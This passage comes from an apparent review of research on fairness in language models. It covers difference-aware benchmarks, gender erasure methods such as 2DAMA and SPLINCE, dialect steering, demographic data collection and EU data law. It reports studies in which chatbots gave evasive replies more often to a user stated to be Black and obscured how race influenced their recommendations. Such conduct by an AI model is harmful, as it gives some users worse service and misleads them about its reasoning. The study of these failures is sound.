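| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.4% → 86.6% | 22% → 87% | 64.6% → 50.0% |

GLM-5.1 fits the theory well. It had answered almost every question with "no difference", and the new prompt helped it far more than it hurt. GPT-5.6-Luna and Qwen2.5-14B got worse overall and were about as accurate as a model that always answers "no difference". Across all ten models, accuracy improved in 18 of 20 cases on the two tests about harmful language, but in only 9 of 20 on the tests about affirmative action and cultural appropriation.

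Zhang and colleagues trace much of this to the first step, deciding whether a question calls for different or equal treatment. Half of the affirmative action questions called for equal treatment, but Qwen2.5-14B labelled every question "difference" and GPT-5.6-Luna labelled 96.7% of them that way. When the researchers supplied the correct labels, GPT-5.6-Luna could act on them, and its accuracy rose to 85.9%.

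On other tests, the label hardly mattered. Kimi-K2.6 labelled almost every question about cultural appropriation "liberty" but still picked the right group in 79% of the cases that called for a distinction. On harmful phrases, Qwen3-8B chose the right group more often with the wrong labels (11.2%) than with the right ones (4.9%). This may be partly because a principle about economic inequality offers little guidance on questions such as who should wear a war bonnet.

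### What the neurons show

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two principles inside seven open models. They kept each affirmative-action question the same, inserted either the correct label or the opposite one, and recorded which neurons changed most. They then switched off the 100 neurons per layer most closely associated with the correct label. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.2 percentage points on questions that required a distinction and by 20.4 points on questions that required equal treatment. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 0.4 points, respectively.

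The selected neurons clearly affect the answers, but the researchers found them by changing a word in the prompt and tested them with that word still there. The neurons may implement the instruction in the label rather than an understanding the model already had of when groups differ.

As further evidence that models default to equal treatment, Zhang and colleagues report that without any label, the "equal treatment" neurons were more active than the "difference" neurons for over 70% of questions in six of the seven models. The models' answers followed this default less consistently. Given the plain affirmative-action question, Qwen2.5-7B picked a group in about 85% of cases where neither group needed help. On the test of harmful assumptions, the scores imply that four of the ten models accused someone of a harmful assumption in all 1,000 cases where nobody had made one. Models that defaulted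 to equal treatment would instead have missed real harmful assumptions. The experiments limited answers to a single token (a word or part of a word), so the models had no room to reason before answering.

The theory therefore explains some models on some tests. Another approach is to train models to make the judgement that the first step requires. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) used explanations from a stronger model to train Llama 3 8B to classify whether a question calls for recognising group differences. Accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.8%. As the model became more accurate, some of its explanations became more harmful, so the researchers identified these and retrained it on safer versions. They caution that their harm measurements rely on toxicity classifiers and language-model judges that were not designed for answers that have to mention demographic groups.

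### Whose answers, and in what format?

A model can also get a low DiffAware score because its answers reflect different values from those built into the test. The affirmative-action questions assume that such measures are necessary to correct for past discrimination in employment. Someone who knows the relevant facts but opposes these measures on principle would answer "no difference" every time and score zero. Another question asks whether a Hindu or a Christian applicant, both with similar experience, should give a paid talk about their personal experience of the religious side of yoga. The expected answer is the Hindu applicant, which some people would consider religious discrimination.

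Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject some of these values. They state the value behind each normative test, invite users to choose the tests that suit their purpose, and advise against averaging the scores. They also acknowledge that four of the eight tests are explicitly about the United States and that the others probably reflect Western norms. The legal questions follow American law as of the end of 2024, so correct answers from a model with more recent information could be marked wrong.

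Some of the questions also allow shortcuts. In the affirmative-action test, the occupations where a group needs help all pay well above the median wage, and those where neither group needs help pay below it. A model could do well by telling high-paying jobs from low-paying ones, without knowing who holds them. In the test of harmful phrases, the questions that call for a distinction compare offensive remarks, while the others compare harmless sentences, such as short descriptions of actors. A high CtxtAware score on that test may mainly show that a model can recognise an insult.

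Finally, a multiple-choice test may not predict how a chatbot behaves in conversation, and small changes to the test's format can affect the result. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, samples from the eight tests in 22 formats. The formats differed only in how they presented the choices and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. For a typical model and test, the format accounted for 90% of the variation in DiffAware and 85% of that in CtxtAware.

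Those percentages could be high even if the format had little effect, because each compares runs of one model on the same questions, where chance was the only other source of variation. The effect on rankings is more troubling. On the tests of harmful phrases and affirmative action, models routinely moved between the top and bottom of the rankings as the format changed, so a developer who tested only one format could pick the wrong model.

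Tang and colleagues prefer to observe how a model behaves in discussions, for example whether it concedes more readily when the other speaker is identified as a Black physician. They count a change in behaviour as unfair only if the person's identity is irrelevant to the discussion. Researchers who use this method still have to decide when identity is relevant, as they do when writing a multiple-choice test.

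## Can a model lose stereotypes and keep the identity information it needs?

When a language model continues "The salesperson laughed because" with a pronoun, "he" and "she" should be about equally likely, because nothing in the sentence states the salesperson's gender. "He" should be far more likely after "The king laughed because". Plain erasure treats every difference between men and women alike, so it pushes the two pronouns towards equal probability in both sentences.

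*Don't Forget About Pronouns* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2022) addresses how to remove gender bias from language models without losing factual gender information. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) present a newer method, 2DAMA, in *Dual Debiasing*. It tries to erase only the part of the gender signal that comes from stereotypes. 2DAMA builds on their earlier DAMA (Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation), which permanently changes a model's weights, so nothing extra has to run when people use the model.

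### How selective erasure works

2DAMA edits feed-forward layers, the parts of a model that process the representation of each word separately. The procedure has five steps.

1. The researchers write 11 templates such as "The ___ laughed because". They fill them with 219 professions that people associate with one gender, which gives 2,409 stereotypical prompts, and with 26 gendered words such as "king" and "queen", which gives 286 factual prompts.
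2. For each prompt, they record what goes into a feed-forward layer and calculate what would have to come out to make a gendered pronoun as likely as possible.
3. They split the layer's output into perpendicular dimensions and measure how strongly each one covaries with the stereotypical signal and with the factual one.
4. They keep a dimension if its covariance with the stereotype is less than $t$ times its covariance with factual gender. They mark the other gender-related dimensions for erasure.
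5. They build the erasure into the layer's weights.

If $F$ is the layer's original weight matrix, the new one is

$$F' = (I - W^{+}\tilde{Q}\,W)\,F.$$

This is the *LEACE* projection from the first section, except that $\tilde{Q}$ covers only the dimensions that failed the test in step 4, whereas $Q$ covered every direction that covaries with the group.

Suppose a layer has three gender-related dimensions with the following invented covariances.

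| Dimension | With stereotype | With factual gender | Ratio | Kept at t = 0.05 | Kept at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| C | 69 | 10 | 6.9 | No | No |

Most of the factual signal is in dimension B, which also carries the stereotype, and no setting of the edit can separate the two there. As a result, the strict setting removes 99% of the stereotype but also 70% of the factual signal. The gentle setting keeps 90% of the factual signal but also 31% of the stereotype.

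The paper's main text reverses the rule in step 4, describing it as erasing the dimensions tied more closely to factual gender. The version above comes from a figure caption and is the only one that fits the results, in which a higher $t$ preserves more factual gender.

### When erasure leaves the facts alone

Limisiewicz and colleagues also present a theorem about when plain erasure would do no harm. Let $Z_b$ be the stereotypical signal and $Z_f$ the factual one. If $P$ is the projection that erases $Z_b$ with the least change to the representation $X$, then under two assumptions

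$$\mathrm{Cov}(PX, Z_f) = \mathrm{Cov}(X, Z_f).$$

The first assumption is conditional independence, meaning that once the representation is known, the stereotype gives no further information about factual gender. The second is that the representation covaries with the two signals along perpendicular directions. The researchers call conditional independence a strong assumption that is unlikely to hold in a real model, so they give up the guarantee and rely on the threshold.

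The assumption about perpendicular directions matters more. Writing out the covariance after erasure gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(PX, Z_f) = \mathrm{Cov}(X, Z_f) - W^{+}QW\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z_f).$$

The last term is the damage to the factual signal. It is zero when the two sets of directions are perpendicular after $W$ has rescaled the data, whether or not the signals are conditionally independent. Directions that were perpendicular before rescaling may not be perpendicular afterward. The theorem leaves out this detail, which Holstege and colleagues point out when they compare their method with *LEACE*.

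The directions in real models are far from perpendicular. In Llama 2 13B, with $t$ at 0.05, 2DAMA erased about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype in each edited layer. It also erased between 54% and 69% of the covariance with factual gender, but would have erased none of it if the directions had been perpendicular. In the first edited layer, it removed 712 dimensions and spared 12. The stereotype was spread thinly over hundreds of dimensions, including some of the few in which factual gender was concentrated.

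### What selective erasure kept

To measure the effect on the model's behaviour, the researchers used professions they had held out from the editing. Each has a stereotypical score $x_s$ and a factual score $x_f$, both running from −1 (female) to 1 (male). They then fitted

$$P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she}) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b.$$

A good edit would bring $a_s$ close to zero and leave $a_f$ where it was.

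| | Original | Plain erasure | Selective erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, stereotype ($a_s$) | 0.234 | 0.118 | 0.128 |
| Llama 2 7B, factual gender ($a_f$) | 0.311 | 0.171 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B, stereotype | 0.244 | 0.098 | 0.119 |
| Llama 2 13B, factual gender | 0.322 | 0.159 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B, stereotype | 0.262 | 0.084 | 0.140 |
| Llama 3 8B, factual gender | 0.333 | 0.157 | 0.209 |

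In Llama 3 8B, selective erasure kept 63% of the factual coefficient, compared with 47% for plain erasure, but it also kept 53% of the stereotype coefficient, compared with 32%. This suggests that selective erasure was milder rather than more precise, and a weaker version of plain erasure might have worked as well. Llama 2 13B gives better evidence of selection, since selective erasure kept an extra 15% of the factual coefficient but also an extra 9% of the stereotype coefficient.

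The selective method compares better with plain erasure on WinoBias, the pronoun test. In Llama 3 8B, the accuracy gap between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that contradict it fell from 36.8 points to 18.8 with plain erasure and 18.7 with selective erasure. The selective method therefore reduced that bias just as much while keeping more factual gender. General ability hardly changed in Llama 2 13B but declined more in Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy on one set of reasoning questions fell from 67.1% to 63.5%. The researchers suggest that they may have edited too many of its layers.

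### Why translation needs a gentler edit

Losing factual gender does more harm in translation, where the wrong form of a word misgenders someone. The researchers edited ALMA-R, a 13-billion-parameter translation model based on Llama 2, and tested it on WinoMT. The stereotype gap in the table is the model's score on people in jobs typical of their gender minus its score on people in atypical jobs. The male-female gap is its score on men minus its score on women, and both gaps would ideally be zero.

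| | Original | Plain erasure | Selective, t = 0.05 | Selective, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech, stereotype gap | 26.3 | 21.6 | 18.0 | 22.4 |
| Czech, male-female gap | 2.1 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 7.2 |
| German, stereotype gap | 30.5 | 20.5 | 22.6 | 22.1 |
| German, male-female gap | 3.7 | 10.0 | 3.3 | −10.1 |

Plain erasure made the Czech translations a little less stereotyped but widened the gap between men and women from almost nothing to 17.7 points. The model had probably lost some of the information that a person was a woman and defaulted to the masculine. The gentle setting cut the gap to 7.2 points, still more than three times the original, but lost most of the improvement on stereotypes.

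In German, the strict setting worked best. The gentle one overcorrected, and the model did 10 points worse on men than on women. That gap of −10.1 is as unequal as the 10.0 that plain erasure produced, although the paper marks lower values as better. A developer would therefore have to tune the threshold separately for each language. Overall translation quality fell only slightly in every case.

The prompts also have to be in the right language. When the researchers edited the model with German prompts and tested it in Czech, the stereotype gap shrank to 15.1, lower than with Czech prompts, but the male-female gap grew to 21.6. The model's representations of job stereotypes seem partly shared between languages, while those of factual gender seem more closely tied to each language's grammar.

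One likely reason for the losses is that the factual prompts all state gender through a noun, such as "king" or "widow". WinoMT sentences usually indicate gender through a pronoun elsewhere in the sentence, as in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her". A method that learns from nouns which information to protect may not protect the link between "doctor" and "her". The list of stereotypes is similarly limited because its scores describe English. The researchers note that women made up over 70% of doctors in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia in 2021, compared with 36% in the United States, so "doctor" need not suggest a man in every language.

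### Protecting the facts by constraint

2DAMA chooses which dimensions to keep and loses whatever factual signal is in the rest. Holstege and colleagues instead write the protection into the mathematical problem. Their method, SPLINCE (an early version of the paper calls it SPLICE), erases a concept $Z$ while preserving the representation's covariance with something the developer wants to keep, $Y$:

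$$\min_P \; E\|PX - X\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX, Z) = 0, \;\; \mathrm{Cov}(PX, Y) = \mathrm{Cov}(X, Y).$$

The first constraint is the one in *LEACE*, and the second is new. For data with an average of zero, the solution is

$$P = W^{+}V(U^{\top}V)^{-1}U^{\top}W.$$

After $W$ rescales the data, the columns of $U$ span the directions perpendicular to those that covary with $Z$. The columns of $V$ span the directions that covary with $Y$ and those that covary with neither $Z$ nor $Y$. The formula requires only that the directions that covary with $Z$ do not overlap with those that covary with $Y$, so $Z$ and $Y$ need not be independent and their directions need not be perpendicular.

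A small example shows how a method can remove a stereotype while preserving factual gender. Suppose a rescaled representation has two numbers, with the stereotype along (1, 0) and factual gender along (0.6, 0.8), so the two directions are partly aligned. LEACE sets the first number to zero, which weakens the factual direction to (0, 0.8). SPLINCE replaces the first number with 0.75 times the second, which reduces the stereotype direction to (0, 0) and leaves the factual direction at (0.6, 0.8).

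SPLINCE puts the remaining information into the form that the rest of the model uses, but it recovers nothing that LEACE destroyed, because the first number now only repeats the second. This is why a linear classifier retrained without regularisation performs the same after either edit, as an earlier section reported. A language model can still benefit from SPLINCE because developers rarely retrain its final layer after an edit.

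In the same example, if factual gender lay along (0.99, 0.14), almost parallel to the stereotype, SPLINCE would have to multiply the second number by about 7, turning small differences between texts into large ones. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE puts preserving $Y$ ahead of keeping the overall change small, and that this can distort the representations.

They tested it on the same kind of prompts as 2DAMA, editing only the last layer. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a profession's score rises by one. A value of 1 means the score has no effect.

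| | Original | *LEACE* | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B, factual gender | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B, stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B, factual gender | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B, stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, factual gender | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLINCE removed the stereotype as well as LEACE did, even reversing it slightly, and left the models relying more on factual gender than LEACE did. It separated stereotype from factual gender more cleanly than 2DAMA did, though the two studies use different scales and sets of professions.

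But the guarantee covers only the covariance, so the model's behavior can still change. The effect of factual gender rose by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and fell by almost a third in Llama 3 8B. When the researchers edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B instead of only the final one, that effect reached 78, five times its original value. A much stronger tendency to call a king "he" may do no harm, but it is still a change in how the model uses factual gender.

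On WinoBias, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than LEACE in two of three Llama models, particularly on sentences that go against the stereotype. Accuracy declined as the researchers applied SPLINCE to more layers. They suggest this may be because it had to preserve so much, since $Y$ covered 40 professions in this test.

SPLINCE's advantage also depends on how strongly the two signals are correlated. In one experiment, the researchers arranged training biographies from Bias in Bios so that 90% of the men and 10% of the women were professors. LEACE then kept only 7% of the squared covariance with being a professor, while SPLINCE kept all of it and classified new biographies more accurately. On the full dataset, where gender is less strongly linked to the 28 occupations, the two methods were practically tied at 81.1% accuracy without retraining.

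### Adding dialect back

A model can also make too little use of identity information. Inserting race-related internal states reduced one bias in Llama 3, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies a similar remedy to dialect more systematically. It examines six open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, that tend to continue African American English (AAE) in standard English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". An existing remedy translates a user's AAE into standard English before the model receives it, which erases the dialect.

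The researchers used a Gemini model to translate 17,495 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection into standard English and then back into AAE. They dropped 16 tweets whose translation failed, leaving 17,479. Three native speakers of AAE checked whether 2,000 of the results had kept their meaning. All three gave the same answer in 91.3% of cases, but this figure measures their agreement rather than the accuracy of the translations.

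The dialect of a post also affected whether models labeled it positive, negative or neutral. To rule out most translation errors, the researchers looked only at posts where a model gave the same label to the original and to the version translated back into AAE. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these posts got a different label in standard English.

To change this behaviour, the researchers used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state while it runs. They took 7,000 pairs of AAE and standard English openings, recorded the internal state at the end of each opening, and averaged the differences between the paired states. They then scaled the average for each layer $l$ to length 1, giving a direction $v_l$ that points from standard English towards AAE. Karvonen and Marks found their direction for race in much the same way, but used it to remove a difference.

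The next step was to choose the layers. The researchers scrambled the AAE words in 1,200 sentences with random noise, then restored the model's original state at one layer at a time. They picked the four layers where restoration did most to bring back a preference for AAE. At each of these layers, and at every word, they changed the internal state $h_l$ to

$$h_l' = h_l + \beta\, w_l\, v_l,$$

where $\beta$ sets the overall strength and $w_l$ gives more weight to layers that mattered more. The choice of layers helped, but the direction itself did most of the work. By one measure of Phi-4's overall preference for standard English, steering four random layers achieved about two thirds of the reduction.

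Each model chose between two continuations, one in AAE and one in standard English. The table shows how often it chose the one in the same dialect as the opening. Fine-tuning here means LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

| Model | AAE: original | AAE: fine-tuned | AAE: steered | Standard English: original | Standard English: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% | 89.1% | 88.7% |
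| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% | 79.7% | 78.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Steering beat fine-tuning in every model, and it also beat prompting with instructions or worked examples. It made the models' sentiment labels more consistent between the dialects and changed their scores on general knowledge and mathematics by no more than 2.5 points. Steering pushes the models towards AAE equally whatever the user writes, but it probably did little damage to their standard English because their preference for standard English after a standard English opening was strong enough to outweigh the push.

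The size of the original problem is harder to determine. Each test item is a tweet cut in two, and the result depends on where the cut falls. Without any steering, Phi-4 matched an AAE opening 40.1% of the time with one way of cutting and 60.1% with another. The researchers explain that a bad cut leaves missing or repeated words where the two versions of a tweet meet, so a model avoids the mismatched continuation for reasons unrelated to dialect. Gemma 3 also matched AAE openings 63.4% of the time in the initial survey but only 42.9% in the steering test. The two used different samples of tweets, but a 20-point difference is far too large to be chance in a test of 2,000 items. It also means the steered model did no better than the unsteered model had in the survey.

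The comparison between steered and unsteered models is more reliable, because both received the same items. A human evaluation also supports its result. Three native AAE speakers compared continuations of 200 openings without knowing which were steered. In 73.0% of their judgements, the steered text matched the writer's dialect better, and in 9.8% the unsteered text did. They found the steered text exaggerated or stereotyped in 5.1% of cases, and the unsteered text in 35.2%. An unsteered model may therefore either correct AAE into standard English or exaggerate it, which complicates the paper's title. The judges were members of the research team, and the paper doesn't say which of the six models wrote the texts.

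Steering also has a trade-off. In Phi-4, the highest strength raised the share of matched AAE continuations to 70.4% on the tweets used for tuning, but lowered the share for standard English from 89.1% to 68.1%. The model would then have answered users who wrote in standard English in AAE about a third of the time.

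## What can go wrong when identity information is kept?

A system that keeps identity information can interpret a dialect or use the right pronoun, but a company may leak or sell the information, or let the system use it to stereotype people. How serious these risks are depends on what the developer uses the information for.

Toxicity detection researchers have used identity information in at least three ways. Sap and colleagues measured how classifiers treated Black and white authors, using the race that Twitter users had stated in a survey. Zhou and colleagues used dialect to correct training labels, but the finished classifier received only the tweet. Halevy and colleagues estimated dialect while the system was running and used the estimate to decide what happened to a flagged tweet.

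| Use | Whose information the developer needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring whether a system fails a group | A sample of users | Leaks, and false conclusions from poor labels |
| Training the system | People whose texts are in the training data | Leaks, and a model that learns stereotypes or wrong labels |
| Deciding individual cases | Every user whom the system might treat differently | Leaks, wrong guesses and stereotyped treatment of a particular person |

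A mistaken label in an audit slightly distorts a percentage, but in Halevy and colleagues' system, mistaken guesses about dialect let through two tweets that were abusive towards Black people. A platform can therefore use identity labels in audits and still refuse to let group membership affect any decision. A translation app can do the reverse and let a woman choose feminine forms without keeping statistics on women.

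### Why an audit needs group labels

Suppose a platform tests its toxicity filter on 10,000 harmless posts, 500 of them in AAE, and then updates the filter.

| | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 other posts | 190 (2%) | 95 (1%) |
| 500 AAE posts | 150 (30%) | 200 (40%) |
| All 10,000 posts | 340 (3.4%) | 295 (2.95%) |

The overall error rate improves even though the filter has become much worse for AAE speakers. Each group counts towards the overall rate in proportion to its size, so a 10-point rise for 5% of the posts adds only half a point. A developer who sees only the bottom row will think the update worked.

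Filling in the other rows requires knowing which posts are in AAE, but an estimate may be good enough. Suppose an estimator finds 64% of the AAE posts and wrongly marks 3% of the others as AAE. It then marks 605 posts as AAE. The filter wrongly flags about 17% of these before the update and 22% after it, so the audit understates the problem but still shows that it is getting worse. This assumes that the estimator's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, but Davidson and colleagues warned that they may be related.

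An audit also doesn't need a label for every user. About 320 randomly chosen harmless AAE posts are enough to measure an error rate of 30% to within roughly five percentage points. Some audits need no personal data. Karvonen and Marks tested hiring models by changing the names on CVs, so they didn't have to ask any applicant's race. But changing names can't test how well a filter handles real AAE.

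### Collecting the labels

*Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) compares three ways of getting demographic labels. People can classify themselves, which is probably the most accurate method and gives them the most control, but many won't answer. Paid workers can label people from photographs or text, which leaves fewer gaps but is less accurate and can't reveal some traits. Software can infer the labels, which is cheap and common but carries some of the greatest risks to accuracy and privacy. With either of the last two methods, people may never learn that a company has classified them.

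Once an organization has the labels, it may share them or find new uses for them. Andrus and Villeneuve report that the dating app Grindr passed users' HIV status to analytics firms. When this became known, far fewer users gave their status. The US government built a tool called PATTERN from prisoners' demographic data and criminal histories to assess their risk of reoffending and guide rehabilitation. In March 2020, the government told the Bureau of Prisons to use the same tool to choose which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic. Removing names from a dataset doesn't fully solve the problem, because other details can still identify a person.

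Sharing data can also expose people who never agreed to it. The US immigration agency ICE bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. If an agency knows who some members of a group are, it can look for others who behave like them. The groups most at risk from surveillance are often the ones fairness researchers most want to count.

The categories themselves cause trouble. A form that offers only "male" and "female" gives a non-binary person no accurate answer. A common American method estimates race from a person's surname and postcode, but only in the broad categories of the census. It groups Asian Americans with Pacific Islanders, which can hide a system's failures for one subgroup. Even an accurate label may not suit the purpose. If people discriminate against those who look or sound Black to them, an audit that uses self-reported race will miss some of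 the victims.

People who decline to answer can also distort an audit. Suppose half of a platform's AAE speakers state their dialect, and the filter wrongly flags 20% of their harmless posts. If it flags 40% of the harmless posts by the half who decline, the true rate is 30%, but the audit reports 20%. The audit would understate the rate in this way if people who had been treated badly were less willing to tell the platform their dialect.

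Andrus and Villeneuve add that a company that holds the labels usually also chooses the definition of fairness. The company can then adjust its system to pass that test without doing much for the people who supplied the data. They don't rule out collecting such data. Without it, discrimination often comes to light only when individuals report it after a system is in use.

### What European law permits

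The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, places some identity information in special categories. The current Article 9(1), quoted in a briefing by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), prohibits processing data that reveal a person's race or ethnicity, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions or union membership. It also covers data about genetics, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used to identify someone. The article has exceptions, but Andrus and Villeneuve report that in practice companies can collect such data only with meaningful consent.

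The Future of Life Institute's *Article 4a* lists the GDPR's special categories of data in its notes on the law, and neither gender nor dialect is among them. A translation service that stores a user's choice of feminine forms still has to follow the GDPR's ordinary rules, but the choice alone is not special-category data. Dialect is less clear, because a label such as "writes in AAE" may reveal ethnic origin, which is on the list.

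The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a separate permission to use special-category data to find and correct bias. At first, only providers (the companies that develop a system) could use it, and only for systems that the Act calls high-risk, such as those used in hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, extended the permission in a new Article 4a. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

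Article 4a now also covers providers of other AI systems and models, as well as deployers, the organisations that use a system. They may process special-category data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Everyone who relies on the article has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
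- The organisation limits re-use by technical means and protects the data, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

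The extension does not require anyone to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems do have that duty, but the Omnibus postponed it to December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law. According to the regulation's preamble, the permission should apply from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date, so that these providers can prepare.

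The permission clearly covers measurement, and it should cover some training, since correcting a bias may require retraining. It does not give general permission to use someone's ethnicity in individual decisions. A platform that wanted to store its users' ethnicity and use it to moderate their posts would need another legal basis.

IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* sets out the dispute over the original, narrower permission. Supporters argue that organisations struggle to find discrimination if they can't use the relevant data. Opponents reply that storing the data is itself a risk, that organisations could abuse the exception, and that having the data doesn't guarantee a fair system. The National Law Review reports that when the Commission proposed the extension, the EU's data-protection bodies asked for a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards. The final text keeps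 the strict-necessity test, but "bias likely to have a negative impact on fundamental rights" could still cover a great deal.

Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* describes another Commission proposal, which would amend the GDPR to give companies a legal ground for processing sensitive data in AI systems when removing the data isn't feasible. This proposal is separate from Article 4a and isn't limited to correcting bias.

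### Do chatbots stereotype users who reveal an identity?

The risks described so far come mostly from collecting and storing information, but a chatbot can also treat a user badly because of something the user has just revealed. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked several chatbots popular at the time for recommendations. The chatbots made racially stereotyped suggestions for all four American racial groups in the study, whether the user stated an identity or only hinted at it. The effect was statistically significant (p < 0.001), though that figure doesn't show how large it was. When users asked about it, the chatbots' answers obscured the influence of race.

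A newer study, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), separates stated identity from dialect. Haq and Saldías gave two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion or politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. They varied only the instruction before each opening.

In three versions, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive and needed help. In two others, there was no profile, but the instruction was written in AAE or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The last was a plain instruction in standard English. Running the six versions on two models produced about 26,600 responses.

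Qwen never refused, so the results on refusals come from Gemma alone. Stating that the user was Black raised the estimated chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating that he was White. The two instructions differed by only one word, which had no bearing on the task, so this is good evidence that Gemma gave the Black user worse service because of his race.

Haq and Saldías counted 1,743 refusals, but only 38 were outright. The rest were evasive replies, such as a request for the full prompt.

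| Instruction | Evasive replies | Share of 2,219 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| States that the user is Black | 630 | 28% |
| States that he is White or Singaporean (average) | 424 | 19% |
| AAE, no profile | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no profile | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish, no profile | 16 | 1% |

The figure for White and Singaporean users is calculated here by subtracting the other rows from the published total. It changes how to read the main finding, that users get better answers by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belong to it. Even White and Singaporean profiles led to more than four times as many evasive replies as the plain instruction, so about 15 points of the 23-percentage-point gap between the stated Black identity and AAE seem to come from adding any profile at all. The mention of a sales job or the request for help may have confused the model, especially as the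 prompts were only sentence fragments.

Haq and Saldías call the low refusal rate a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past a model's safety training. The AAE result doesn't support this, because Gemma evaded slightly more often after the AAE instruction than after the plain one. Only Singlish led to fewer evasions.

The researchers also report that answers to instructions in dialect were less sanitised. In one example, the models wrote vaguely about a politician's "legal trouble" for users with a stated Black or Singaporean identity, but mentioned his conviction and prison term when the instructions were in dialect. Across all the prompts, the differences between groups were small. Compared with the plain instruction, AAE added 0.006 to the average probability that a classifier would judge an answer negative towards its subject, and Singlish added 0.016.

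The dialect results are also the least certain part of the study. The researchers represented each dialect with a single instruction, which they wrote with help from a language model and checked against linguistic descriptions, not with native speakers. A different AAE sentence might have produced a different result. Other research gives more reason to worry about dialect. Haq and Saldías cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named their race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect indicated it.

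### Is the harm in having the information or in using it?

A leak can hurt someone even if no model ever used the leaked information, and the only sure protection is not to store it. Stereotyping, by contrast, depends on how the model uses the information. Suppose a user mentions that she is Muslim and asks for a dinner recipe. A chatbot that leaves out pork is using her religion sensibly, although it should let her correct that assumption. If she then asks for a film and the chatbot uses the same information to suggest only films about the Middle East, it has replaced her tastes with a guess based on her religion.

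Race was irrelevant to the task in Haq and Saldías's experiment, so a model could have ignored it without doing the task worse. The same was true of the hiring experiment, where removing race and gender from the models' internal states worked well. Recommendations are harder because the user's identity is sometimes relevant. Kantharuban and colleagues propose that chatbots should tell users when identity has influenced a recommendation. Users could then object, but the chatbot would have to report accurately what influenced its recommendations, which the chatbots in their study failed to do.

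Deleting a stored profile doesn't prevent stereotyping either, because a model can pick up clues about identity from the conversation. A platform that doesn't ask about race may still give stereotyped answers to someone who writes in African American English, and its operators are less likely to notice the pattern without data on users' race.

### Erasing identity without labels

A company that doesn't want to collect identity labels can try to remove identity information using other text that hints at identity. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* with Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Their models predicted whether readers would find an answer helpful, and recognised helpful answers more reliably for some groups of writers than for others.

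Shao and colleagues used linear erasure, but replaced the group label with a representation of the "About me" text on the writer's profile. Let $x_i$ represent the question and answer, and $h_i$ the profile of the person who wrote the answer. They calculated

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i h_i^{\top}, \qquad \hat{x} = (I - U_k U_k^{\top})\,x.$$

The matrix $\Omega$ records how the answers and profiles vary together. The columns of $U_k$ are the $k$ directions in the answers' representations where this link is strongest, and the second formula removes them. The researchers set $k$ to 50. A label with two groups would give only one direction, but a profile may contain clues to someone's country, education and job at once.

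The table shows results for writers from different countries, averaged over three models. The gap measures how much the groups differ in the share of helpful answers that the models recognise. A gap of zero means no difference.

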